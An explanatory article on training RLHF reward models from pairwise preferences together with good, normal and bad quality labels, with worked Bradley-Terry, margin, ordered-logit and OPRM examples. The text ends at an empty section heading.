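# Training reward models on good, normal and bad labels together with pairwise preferences

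## What comparisons tell a reward model and what they leave out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for the response's quality. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that comes after the language model has learned to predict text. People judge a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict those judgments. Its scores then replace human judgments while the language model produces far more text than anyone could read. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives, meaning that training pushes the language model toward responses that score high, on the assumption that a high score tracks what people want.

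The judgments are usually comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another language model, sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. This produces a preference pair, made up of a chosen response and a rejected one. Some projects collect several pairs at once by having annotators rank more than two responses. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs. Annotators sometimes also record how strong their preference is, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred.

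People often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score, one that means the same thing from one response to the next. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives this as the standard reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores. For example, annotators can often easily tell which of two essays is better, even though whether they give a middling essay a 5 or a 6 out of ten depends on the annotator and the time of day.

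### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. Each contestant i has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) lets the score rᵢ be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

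P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

In reward modelling the contestants are responses to a prompt x, and the score r(x, y) of a response y comes from a neural network, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, the training loss for the pair is

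L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2. Training therefore raises the score of the response the annotator chose relative to the other, most strongly when the network has the order wrong.

The analogy with sport is imperfect because a response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models met in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. With one comparison per response, N responses give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. Reward modelling still works because the network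 predicts scores from the text instead of estimating each one separately, so every pair also affects the scores of similar responses. Under some regularity assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one, up to an additive constant, as the number of pairs grows.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be the wrong model for the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits when the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, and they warn that it may not fit when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one. When it doesn't fit, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the annotators' preferences. This limitation is separate from the gap that coarse labels are meant to fill, which exists even when the model fits perfectly.

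### The level that no comparison fixes

Take a reward model r and any function c that depends on the prompt alone. Define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any pair of responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)]

= r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every preference pair, and adding more pairs would not distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition about Bradley-Terry probabilities. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) adds that r and r′ also have the same accuracy on pairs and the same ranking within each prompt, so a benchmark built from comparisons within a prompt cannot detect the shift either.

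The function c(x) can be +7 for one prompt and −40 for the next, so adding it can change how scores compare across prompts. Introductions to the subject often mention only the weaker fact that one can add the same constant to every score, which is harmless because all the scores move together.

A small example shows the damage. Prompt A asks why ice floats on water. One response gives the reason (water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid) and is good. The other offers only that ice is lighter than water, which is true but thin; call it normal. Prompt B asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. One response sets out the multiplication properly, slips at the end and arrives at 418. The other is "41", with no working. Both are wrong and both are bad, though an annotator would choose the first. Here are two sets of scores for the four responses:

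| Response | Quality | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen: the reason ice floats | good | 3 | 3 |
| A, rejected: "lighter than water" | normal | 1 | 1 |
| B, chosen: 418, with working | bad | −2 | 5 |
| B, rejected: 41, no working | bad | −3 | 4 |

The second set differs from the first only in adding 7 to the scores of both responses to B. In both sets, the chosen response leads by 2 on prompt A and by 1 on prompt B, so the losses are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.44. The two preference pairs therefore give no reason to prefer the first set, even though it ranks the good answer highest and the second ranks two wrong products above a correct explanation.

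Could annotators compare responses across prompts instead? Sun and colleagues argue that they should, since theory gives no reason to stay within one prompt, and they show that under certain assumptions such comparisons yield more reliable annotations, because the gaps in quality are larger on average. Comparing a response to A with a response to B would stop c from cancelling, and enough links of this kind would tie all the prompts to one scale. But one constant for the whole dataset would still be free. The annotators would have lined up every response in a single queue and marked no point in it where the acceptable ones begin. (They would also have to decide whether an account of ice is better than a botched multiplication, which is easy here and will often be strange.)

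A trained network still outputs some level for each prompt. If the comparisons do not determine that level, it presumably comes from the network's starting weights, its architecture and whatever features the prompts share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between prompts' average scores. On the validation part of HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated single responses, that share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six released reward models and about zero for the human ratings on the same prompts.

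The Bradley-Terry loss is probably not the only cause, since three of the six models had learned from ratings of single responses and showed the clustering as well. The prompt-level part of the score also carries some information. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts, subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the models worse at picking out good responses from the whole pool. So a model can get a prompt's overall score level partly right even though comparisons don't determine it. But that level isn't reliable, and any use of a reward model that needs a cut-off for acceptable responses depends on it.

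### Three kinds of richer label

Annotators can supply more than a winner, and what they supply comes in kinds that are easy to confuse.

A quality label is a coarse judgment of a single response on an absolute scale, here good, normal or bad. An annotator would label the answer "41" bad even without having seen another response.

A comparison grade records whether one response is slightly better, better or much better than another. An annotator might grade the full explanation of floating ice as "better" than the thin one, but that grade has no meaning for either explanation alone.

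A fine numerical score is also a judgment of a single response, but on a scale with many more steps, such as 3.7 out of 5 for the explanation of ice. Such scores often come from averaging. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o score responses on several dimensions, including truthfulness and helpfulness, then averaged the scores and converted the averages to good, normal and bad labels. This conversion is simple, but nobody can recover the scores from the labels, or derive either scores or labels from a comparison grade.

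For example, a developer who sees only the grade "much better" cannot tell whether the chosen response is good and the rejected one bad, or whether both are wrong. The two answers to 17 × 24 are both wrong, but the one with a sound method and a single slip is arguably much better than the bare "41".

In practice, people treat graded preferences and quality labels as near equivalents. Chen and colleagues report that for the reward model INF-ORM, GPT-4o graded each pair, and the grade set the pair's weight in the loss: 1 for slightly better, 3 for better and 10 for much better. For one of their baselines, they derived the same weights from quality labels, with 1 for a pair with equal labels, 3 for a pair one level apart and 10 for a good response against a bad one. This substitution is reasonable as a rough guide, but it changes the data. The two wrong products would have weight 10 if graded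 "much better", but weight 1 based on their equal labels. The label-based weights also don't distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones, since both get weight 1.

More detailed grades do not recover the missing level as long as the loss still works on the difference between two scores. The term c(x) still cancels if we multiply the loss by a weight or require the chosen response to lead by a larger margin when the grade is stronger.

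With an absolute judgment it stops cancelling. Suppose the reward model has to match a target for each response, and the training loss is the squared error. For the responses to one prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split that loss into two parts:

average squared error = (spread of the errors around their own average) + (average score − average target)².

Adding c(x) to the scores changes the second part of the loss but not the first. If the target for "bad" is −2, the first set of scores in the table above gives prompt B an average of −2.5, so the second part of the loss is 0.25. The second set gives an average of 4.5, so the second part is 42.25. Two "bad" labels are enough to rule out the second set, which the comparisons allowed.

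The coarse labels also do some harm, because the squared error pulls the scores of both wrong answers toward −2 even though the annotator judged one better than the other. Comparisons capture such differences between answers with the same label, but the labels are still needed to set the overall level of the scores.

### The six combinations

Putting a quality label on each response of a preference pair gives nine possible combinations. Three of them contradict the preference, because the chosen response has the lower label: normal over good, bad over normal, and bad over good. Chen and colleagues treat these as annotation errors and removed them; they made up less than 0.1% of the data. Six combinations remain:

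| Chosen | Rejected | Do the labels alone settle the order? |
|---|---|---|
| good | normal | yes |
| good | bad | yes |
| normal | bad | yes |
| good | good | no |
| normal | normal | no |
| bad | bad | no |

Without labels, a preference pair could belong to any of the six rows. In the first three rows, the labels already give the order, so the comparison adds nothing to it. The labels also show where the two responses sit on the scale. In the last three rows, only the comparison gives the order. The pair for prompt A belongs in the first row and the pair for prompt B in the last, and the Bradley-Terry loss handles both in the same way.

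A single training objective has to keep a response's reward within the range for its label and still separate it from other responses with the same label. Chen and colleagues do this with a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, but there are simpler ways to combine labels and comparisons. Experiments are needed to determine whether the labels improve the reward model enough to be worth collecting, and how many levels to use. Three is a convenient number, but it is not obvious that two would be too few or ten too many.

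## Ways to combine absolute labels with comparisons in one training objective

Quality labels can set the level of a reward model's scores only if adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt changes the training loss. It does not change the Bradley-Terry loss or several losses that take quality labels as an input. Methods for combining labels with comparisons differ in what information they keep from the labels. Developers can turn the labels into pairs, use the gap between two labels to adjust the Bradley-Terry loss, add a separate loss term for each label, train on absolute judgments before comparisons, or treat labels and comparisons as two kinds of evidence about one hidden score.

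### Turning labels into pairs

The simplest construction pairs each response with every response to the same prompt that has a lower label, and trains on those pairs alone:

L = −log σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)) for all i and j where yᵢ has a higher label than yⱼ.

The loss uses only the order of the two labels. It ignores how far apart they are and where they fall on the scale, and it discards every pair with equal labels. The question about floating ice would give one pair (good over normal), but the two wrong answers to 17 × 24 are both bad, so this prompt would contribute no training data.

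UltraFeedback is a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 scored every response on four attributes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2-Preference* how other researchers converted these scores into preference pairs: they averaged each response's four scores, took the top response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Chen and colleagues included these pairs in their training data.

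The advantage of converting absolute labels into pairs is that it removes differences in generosity between raters. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate, from 1 to 9, hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They formed pairs only within one scientist's ratings. If a rating is the quality of the hypothesis plus the rater's usual generosity, the generosity cancels when we subtract one of these ratings from the other. The reward model they trained on biologists' pairs predicted held-out judgments of novelty with 69% accuracy, while the best public reward model they tried was at chance on novelty. But the subtraction also removes information about how good the hypotheses are overall, so a scientist who thought all five were poor can produce the same pairs as one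 who admired all five.

Wang and colleagues could test conversion directly, because their annotators had both rated single responses and compared them. They trained a language model separately on the annotators' own comparisons and on pairs made from the ratings. Both times they used direct preference optimization, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. This win rate was 38.1% before training, 40.4% after training on the comparisons, and 32.6% after training on the converted pairs. Ties may explain part of the difference. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and conversion loses all of those preferences.

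### Using the gap between two labels

When a dataset has both comparisons and labels, a developer can keep the comparison and let the labels say how much it should count. Write Δ for the lead of the chosen response, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). The gap between the labels can enter the loss in three places:

- as a margin m: L = −log σ(Δ − m)
- as a weight w: L = −w log σ(Δ)
- as a soft target q: L = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

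With a margin m, the chosen response must score m higher than the rejected one before the loss falls to 0.69, the plain loss at a tie. A weight w makes the pair count as if it appeared w times in the data. A soft target treats the preference as holding with probability q, so the loss is lowest when the score gap Δ is log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.4 for q = 0.6 and 2.2 for q = 0.9. Larger gaps raise the loss, so training stops widening the gap at that point, which doesn't happen with a margin or a weight.

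Wang and colleagues worked out what margins and weights do to a pair that annotators had graded "much better", a grade they code as 3:

| Lead of the chosen response | Plain loss | With margin 3 | With weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

They object to the margin because it gives a loss of 2.13 to a pair that the model already has in the right order. The slopes of the two losses also matter, since they determine how hard training pushes the scores apart. At a lead of 1, the slopes are similar, at 0.88 for the margin and 0.81 for the weight. At a lead of 5, they are 0.12 and 0.02, so the margin keeps widening gaps that the weight would barely change.

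There is little evidence on which is better. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Models trained only on comparisons scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with the margin and 92.7 with the weight. Bao and colleagues used a margin proportional to the gap between two ratings and tried multiplying it by 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The best multiplier was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, where the margin evidently did not help.

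The weights that Chen and colleagues derive from quality labels multiply the loss in this way, although they call them margins. They reduce the six combinations of labels to three cases:

| Weight | Combinations of labels, chosen first |
|---|---|
| 1 | good and good; normal and normal; bad and bad |
| 3 | good and normal; normal and bad |
| 10 | good and bad |

Only a weight of 10 identifies both labels, and even then the loss depends on the scores only through Δ. The two sets of scores in the earlier example differ by 7 on the multiplication prompt. With weight 3 on the ice pair and 1 on the multiplication pair, the total loss is 3 × 0.13 + 0.31, or about 0.69, for both sets. Even with weights based on the labels, the two wrong products can still outscore the correct explanation.

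The weights also have the odd effect of giving the most influence to comparisons that add little new information. Pairs with equal labels count least, even though only the comparison gives their order, while a comparison of a good response with a bad one counts ten times as much. This may still be sensible if annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, as Wang and colleagues suggest in defence of weighting.

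### Single-response scores from comparisons alone

Some recent reward models are language models that write an assessment of a response and end it with a score. These scores look absolute because the model assesses one response at a time on a stated scale. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model from preference pairs, without any ratings.

For each pair, the model writes n assessments of the chosen response and n of the rejected one, using criteria that it adapts to the prompt. Let s̄⁺ and s̄⁻ be the two average scores. Reinforcement learning then rewards each assessment separately:

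reward for score sᵢ⁺ of the chosen response = f(sᵢ⁺ − s̄⁻) if sᵢ⁺ > s̄⁻, otherwise 0

reward for score sⱼ⁻ of the rejected response = f(s̄⁺ − sⱼ⁻) if sⱼ⁻ < s̄⁺, otherwise 0

The function f is 1.2 for a lead of up to 2 and 1.4 for a larger one. Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 7 and 5, averaging 6, and the rejected one gets 6 and 4, averaging 5. The assessments that ended in 7 and 4 each get a reward of 1.2, and the other two get nothing. There is also a penalty for badly formatted output. When Jian and colleagues tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any positive lead, their 8-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training. They think it had learned to get the full reward from tiny differences.

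Adding 2 to all four scores leaves every lead and every reward unchanged, provided the new scores are still on the scale. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, PaTaRM therefore does not determine the absolute level of the scores. That level has to come from the wording of the criteria, how the base model tends to use a scale, or the supervised training before reinforcement learning, which itself uses data built from pairs. These sources may give a usable level, but the comparisons do not correct it if it is wrong.

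PaTaRM scored lower than a Bradley-Terry model with the same training data and 8-billion-parameter base on RewardBench (84.3 against 86.3), but higher on RM-Bench (78.7 against 70.3), which varies the style of responses to test whether a reward model's scores depend on their substance. The 14-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern. These results are decent evidence that a written assessment helps with ordering responses, but they don't show whether a 7 on one prompt means the same as a 7 on another, because the experiments compare responses to the same prompt.

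### Adding a term for each label

To make the level count, the loss needs a term that looks at one response by itself:

L = −log σ(Δ) + λ [ℓ(r(x, y⁺), label of y⁺) + ℓ(r(x, y⁻), label of y⁻)].

The pointwise loss ℓ measures how badly a score fits its label, and λ sets how much the labels count against the comparison.

The clearest case has two labels. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, whose score C(x, y) should be high for harmful responses. Annotators say which of two responses is more harmful and also whether each one is safe or unsafe. Let y₁ be the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the loss, which for one pair is

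L = −log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ C(x, y₂)).

The comparison term puts the two costs in order, and the other terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Adding 7 to both costs for one prompt leaves the comparison term unchanged, but any safe response then adds more to the loss.

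Dai and colleagues point out that this is still a Bradley-Terry model. It includes an imaginary response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An annotator who calls a response unsafe has in effect judged it more harmful than y₀, and the probability of that judgment is σ(C(x, y) − 0). Because y₀ is the same for every prompt, it makes costs comparable across prompts, which ordinary comparisons do not. Safe RLHF uses this zero point when it trains the language model to be helpful while keeping its expected cost below a limit.

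*BeaverTails* (2023) had described the same combination of pairwise comparisons and cost signs a few months earlier, for a cost model built on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. It reports separate accuracies for the sign of the cost and the order of a pair, which is good practice because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

A safe/unsafe label indicates which side of a border a response is on, but not how far it is from that border. Good, normal and bad labels create two borders, and a developer has to decide how to treat the middle label. The easiest option is to give each label a numerical target, say 2, 0 and −2, and use the squared error (r − target)² as ℓ. This uses the level of the reward, but it assumes that good is exactly as far above normal as normal is above bad, which nobody checked with the annotators.

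Minimizing squared error on single responses also helps with ordering. The error in a predicted gap is the difference between the two individual errors, so its square is at most twice the sum of their squares. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses this kind of inequality to argue that lower pointwise error also lowers an upper bound on misordering. The argument holds when the true scores differ clearly, but two responses with the same label have the same target, so a perfectly accurate pointwise model gives them equal scores. The paper's model has one output head for comparisons and another for ratings of several attributes, so one score doesn't have to minimize both losses.

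### When the label term and the comparison term conflict

Whether the label and comparison terms push the scores in the same direction depends mostly on the pair's labels. If a good response beats a bad one, their targets of 2 and −2 are already 4 apart. The comparison loss at that gap is only 0.02, so it has little further effect on the scores. If both responses are bad, like the two wrong products, the comparison term pushes their scores apart while the label term pulls both toward the same target.

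For one such pair we can calculate where the scores settle. By symmetry they lie equally far above and below −2, and the total loss at a gap of Δ is

log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + λΔ²/2.

This is smallest where λΔ = σ(−Δ). The result for the two wrong products depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Gap | Score of 418, with working | Score of 41, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −1.80 | −2.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | −1.18 | −2.82 |
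| 0.01 | 3.36 | −0.32 | −3.68 |

At λ = 1, the labels almost cancel the effect of the annotator's preference. At λ = 0.01, the comparison moves the better wrong answer's score closer to the target for normal than to the target for bad. Some value in between preserves both the labels and the preference, but the right λ depends on how far apart the targets are and how many comparisons include each response.

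A sign label is gentler than a numerical target because it has no single point to pull toward. Two safe responses can have costs of −1 and −5 and satisfy everything. Even so, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) constructs a case in which comparisons push a safe response over the border. One safe response has a cost of −0.9. A second is also safe, but annotators judge it more harmful than the other in N comparisons, while its safe label enters the loss K times. Its cost C₂ settles where

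σ(C₂) = (N/K) σ(−C₂ − 0.9).

In the example, N is K(K − 1)/2, the number of pairs among K responses. With five responses, N/K is 2 and C₂ is about 0.1, so the model classifies a safe response as unsafe. The same error occurs whenever N/K is above 1.73.

The example relies on two disputable assumptions. It fixes the cost of the safer response at −0.9. If training could lower that cost as well, both responses could stay below zero with any gap between them, and the conflict would disappear. The number of label terms is also doubtful. In the loss from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, every comparison comes with a label term for each of its two responses, so N/K is 1 and C₂ settles at −0.45, safely on the correct side. The example does show that many comparisons can outweigh a label when something limits the range of the scores, as early stopping or regularization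 may do in a real network, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Ratings first, comparisons second

A developer can use the two terms one after the other instead of balancing them. The best-documented case is Wang and colleagues' work at Nvidia from October 2024. Their reward model briefly topped a RewardBench leaderboard of more than 140 models. The experiment is still useful because it used the same responses for both kinds of judgment.

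Annotators first rated each response in a pair on five attributes, including helpfulness, with five levels per attribute. They then chose one of six comparison grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could also mark both responses as invalid, which is an absolute judgment (roughly, bad and bad), but Wang and colleagues excluded those annotations. They also dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or had no preference on average, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

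The first stage trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to predict the helpfulness rating h, from 0 to 4, by minimizing (r(x, y) − h)². The second stage starts from those weights and minimizes −w log σ(Δ), where the comparison grade determines whether the weight w is 1, 2 or 3.

| Training data, in order | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 93.7 |
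| Ratings, then pairs made from the same ratings | 92.9 |
| Comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 |

Adding a Bradley-Terry stage on pairs made from the ratings brought no gain (fourth row), so the improvement to 93.7 seems to come from what annotators added by comparing responses. Training with Bradley-Terry first and ratings second did worse than training on ratings alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scores after Bradley-Terry training, which run from about −35 to 5 and so give the rating stage very large initial errors. They reached their final 94.1 with ExPO, which extrapolates the change in the weights from the first stage to the second.

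These differences are small. With 2,985 test pairs, sampling error alone is about half a point on each score. For each method, Wang and colleagues also evaluated several saved versions of the model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which inflates every score in the table. After the maintainers of RewardBench told them that 42 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, they retrained the combined model without those prompts, and it scored 93.3. Comparisons plausibly add something to ratings here, but we can't tell how much from the table.

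The drawback of the second stage is clearer, since the scores lose the absolute level learned from the ratings. The ratings-only model gives scores that mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The final model's scores on RewardBench range from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scores −15 is as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. Wang and colleagues warn that its scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of other responses to the same prompt. The second-stage loss has no term that preserves the absolute level, so anyone who wants to keep it would have to leave the rating term in the loss during the second stage, and would again face the problem of choosing λ.

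### One hidden score with learned cut-points

The remaining construction treats a label and a comparison as two noisy observations of the same hidden score. For the labels it uses the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. Two cut-points, τ₁ < τ₂, divide the line of scores into three stretches. An annotator perceives the score r with some logistic noise and reports bad, normal or good according to where the perceived value lands:

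P(bad) = σ(τ₁ − r)

P(normal) = σ(τ₂ − r) − σ(τ₁ − r)

P(good) = σ(r − τ₂)

The probabilities of the three labels add up to 1. Training fits the cut-points together with the network, so nobody has to assume the labels are evenly spaced.

Let the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model on the same r, with a factor κ > 0 that allows them to be more or less noisy than the labels. If the judgments are independent given the scores, the joint likelihood of all the data is

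[product over pairs of σ(κ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))] × [product over labelled responses of P(label | r(x, y))].

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this, which is the sum of a comparison term and a label term, as in the previous construction. A pair without labels contributes only to the comparison term, and a labelled response that isn't in a pair contributes only to the label term, so the two kinds of data don't have to cover the same responses.

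For the four responses from the earlier example, with τ₁ = −1, τ₂ = 2 and κ = 1, the comparisons add 0.44 to the loss under both sets of scores. The four labels add 1.24 under the first set (3, 1, −2, −3) and 11.81 under the second (3, 1, 5, 4). Nearly all of the 11.81 comes from the two wrong products, which score far above the cut-point for good. Moving the cut-points can't fix this, because no choice of them makes a score of 3 good and a score of 5 bad.

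The ordered logit is closely related to the cost model in Safe RLHF. With two labels and a single cut-point fixed at zero they are identical. With three labels, each cut-point acts like an imaginary response on a border. Good means beating the upper one and bad means losing to the lower one. For normal, a little algebra gives

P(normal) = σ(r − τ₁) × σ(τ₂ − r) × (1 − exp(−(τ₂ − τ₁))).

In words, the response beats the lower cut-point and loses to the upper one, and the last factor depends only on the distance between them. That factor shrinks to zero as the cut-points approach each other, which prevents training from reducing the middle label's range to nothing as long as some responses have that label.

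The label term still conflicts with comparisons between normal responses. P(normal) is highest halfway between the cut-points, so the label term pulls both scores toward that point, much as a numerical target would. Good and bad labels push scores outward with no fixed target, so two bad responses can both move down, the worse one further, which is consistent with both the labels and the comparison. Training also fits the weighting between labels and comparisons through κ and the cut-points, which is more principled than picking λ by hand. But the assumption of independence is doubtful when the same annotator labels two responses and then compares them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between their annotators' preferences and the differences in helpfulness ratings. If one misreading causes both judgments, the likelihood counts it as two independent pieces of evidence.

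Sharing the cut-points across all prompts fixes the level of the scores. Adding one constant to every score and to both cut-points is harmless, because the cut-points move with the scores. But if annotators are stricter on easy prompts than on hard ones, and a developer gives each prompt its own cut-points to account for this, an arbitrary constant c(x) can shift the scores and cut-points for that prompt together, so the level is no longer fixed.

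Separate cut-points for each annotator are safer, as long as annotators label overlapping prompts. The survey by Bao and colleagues lacks that overlap because each scientist judged ideas drawn from their own paper, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether a scientist was generous or the ideas were good. Chen and colleagues' Region Tuning fixes the cut-points in advance instead of learning them, placing them between 3 and 4 and between 6 and 7 on a nine-point scale.

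## A reward model that outputs a probability for each rating

Fixed cut-points on a nine-point scale need a reward model whose output lies on that scale. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen and colleagues build one, the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which outputs a probability for each rating. OPRM can learn from preference pairs alone or from pairs plus quality labels. ritzzai's *OPRM* collection on Hugging Face has public weights for versions from 7 to 72 billion parameters, trained with and without the labels.

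### From a prompt to nine probabilities

OPRM is an ordinary language model with no added scoring layer. Its input is a fixed prompt template filled in with a conversation and one response to it. The template includes an instruction to act as an expert evaluator, the criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness for general data) and a scale on which 1 to 3 means bad performance, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. It ends with "Score:", so the natural continuation is a digit.

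The model doesn't have to write that digit. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a digit) that could come next. OPRM takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" and divides each by their sum:

p(k) = probability of token "k" / (probability of "1" + … + probability of "9").

If the nine digits together have a probability of 0.8 and "7" has 0.4, then p(7) is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The scale stops at 9 because most language models split "10" into two tokens, and computing its probability would take more than one pass through the network.

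### The loss for a preference pair

Each preference pair gives two distributions, p⁺ for the chosen response and p⁻ for the rejected one. Draw one rating from each, independently. The chosen response wins if its rating is higher, which happens with probability

P = Σₖ p⁺(k) × [p⁻(1) + … + p⁻(k − 1)],

where k runs from 1 to 9. The loss is −log P.

Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.5 on 7 and 0.5 on 5, and the rejected one has 0.2 on 8, 0.4 on 5 and 0.4 on 2. There are six possible draws:

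| | Rejected gets 8 (0.2) | Rejected gets 5 (0.4) | Rejected gets 2 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen gets 7 (0.5) | loss, 0.1 | win, 0.2 | win, 0.2 |
| Chosen gets 5 (0.5) | loss, 0.1 | tie, 0.2 | win, 0.2 |

The wins add up to P = 0.6, so the training loss is 0.51. The average ratings are 6 and 4.4, but these averages don't determine the loss. If the chosen response had all its probability on 6, and the rejected one had 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 5, the averages would be the same but P would be 1 and the loss zero.

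P does not include ties, which preference pairs never record. In the example, the chosen response wins with probability 0.6, the rejected one wins with probability 0.2, and they tie with probability 0.2. Because ties are possible, two responses with identical distributions each win less than half the time. If both distributions are uniform over the nine ratings, P is 4/9 and the loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores. If both put all their probability on 8, P is zero and the loss is infinite. Training therefore has to separate two responses even when they are almost equally good.

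### From nine probabilities to one score

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning need one number per response. OPRM uses the expected rating, r(x, y) = Σₖ k × p(k).

Chen and colleagues report that picking the most likely rating instead of the expected rating lowers performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produces so many ties. For example, the model might give one response a probability of 0.6 for a rating of 8 and 0.4 for a 9, and another response 0.6 for an 8 and 0.4 for a 6. Their most likely ratings tie at 8, but their expected ratings are 8.4 and 7.2.

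Language models that were not trained as reward models provide independent evidence for this. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked four models to judge responses on a scale from 1 to 9. The probability-weighted average did better than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench responses one at a time without first writing an explanation, its accuracy was 84.0% with the most likely rating and 88.0% with the average. The most likely rating tied on 17% of pairs, each of which counts as half right. The average got 72% of those pairs right, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also find that scores computed from the whole distribution usually do better, but the best range of scores varies with the judge and the dataset, so there is probably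 nothing special about 1 to 9.

The response with the higher expected rating isn't always the one more likely to win, and OPRM's training maximizes the win probability. Suppose one response has a 0.6 probability of being rated 6 and a 0.4 probability of being rated 1, while another is certain to be rated 5. The first wins with probability 0.6, but its expected rating is only 4. This difference seems to matter little in practice. With GPT-4o as the judge, Wang, Zhang and Choi got 87.8% on RewardBench by comparing win probabilities and 88.0% by comparing expected ratings.

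Win probabilities can also form a cycle. Suppose three responses each have equal probability on three ratings: A on 2, 4 and 9, B on 1, 6 and 8, and C on 3, 5 and 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three have an expected rating of 5. Ranking by expected rating always gives a consistent order, but it assumes equal steps between ratings, whereas the loss uses only which rating is higher.

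### How OPRM relates to the Bradley-Terry model

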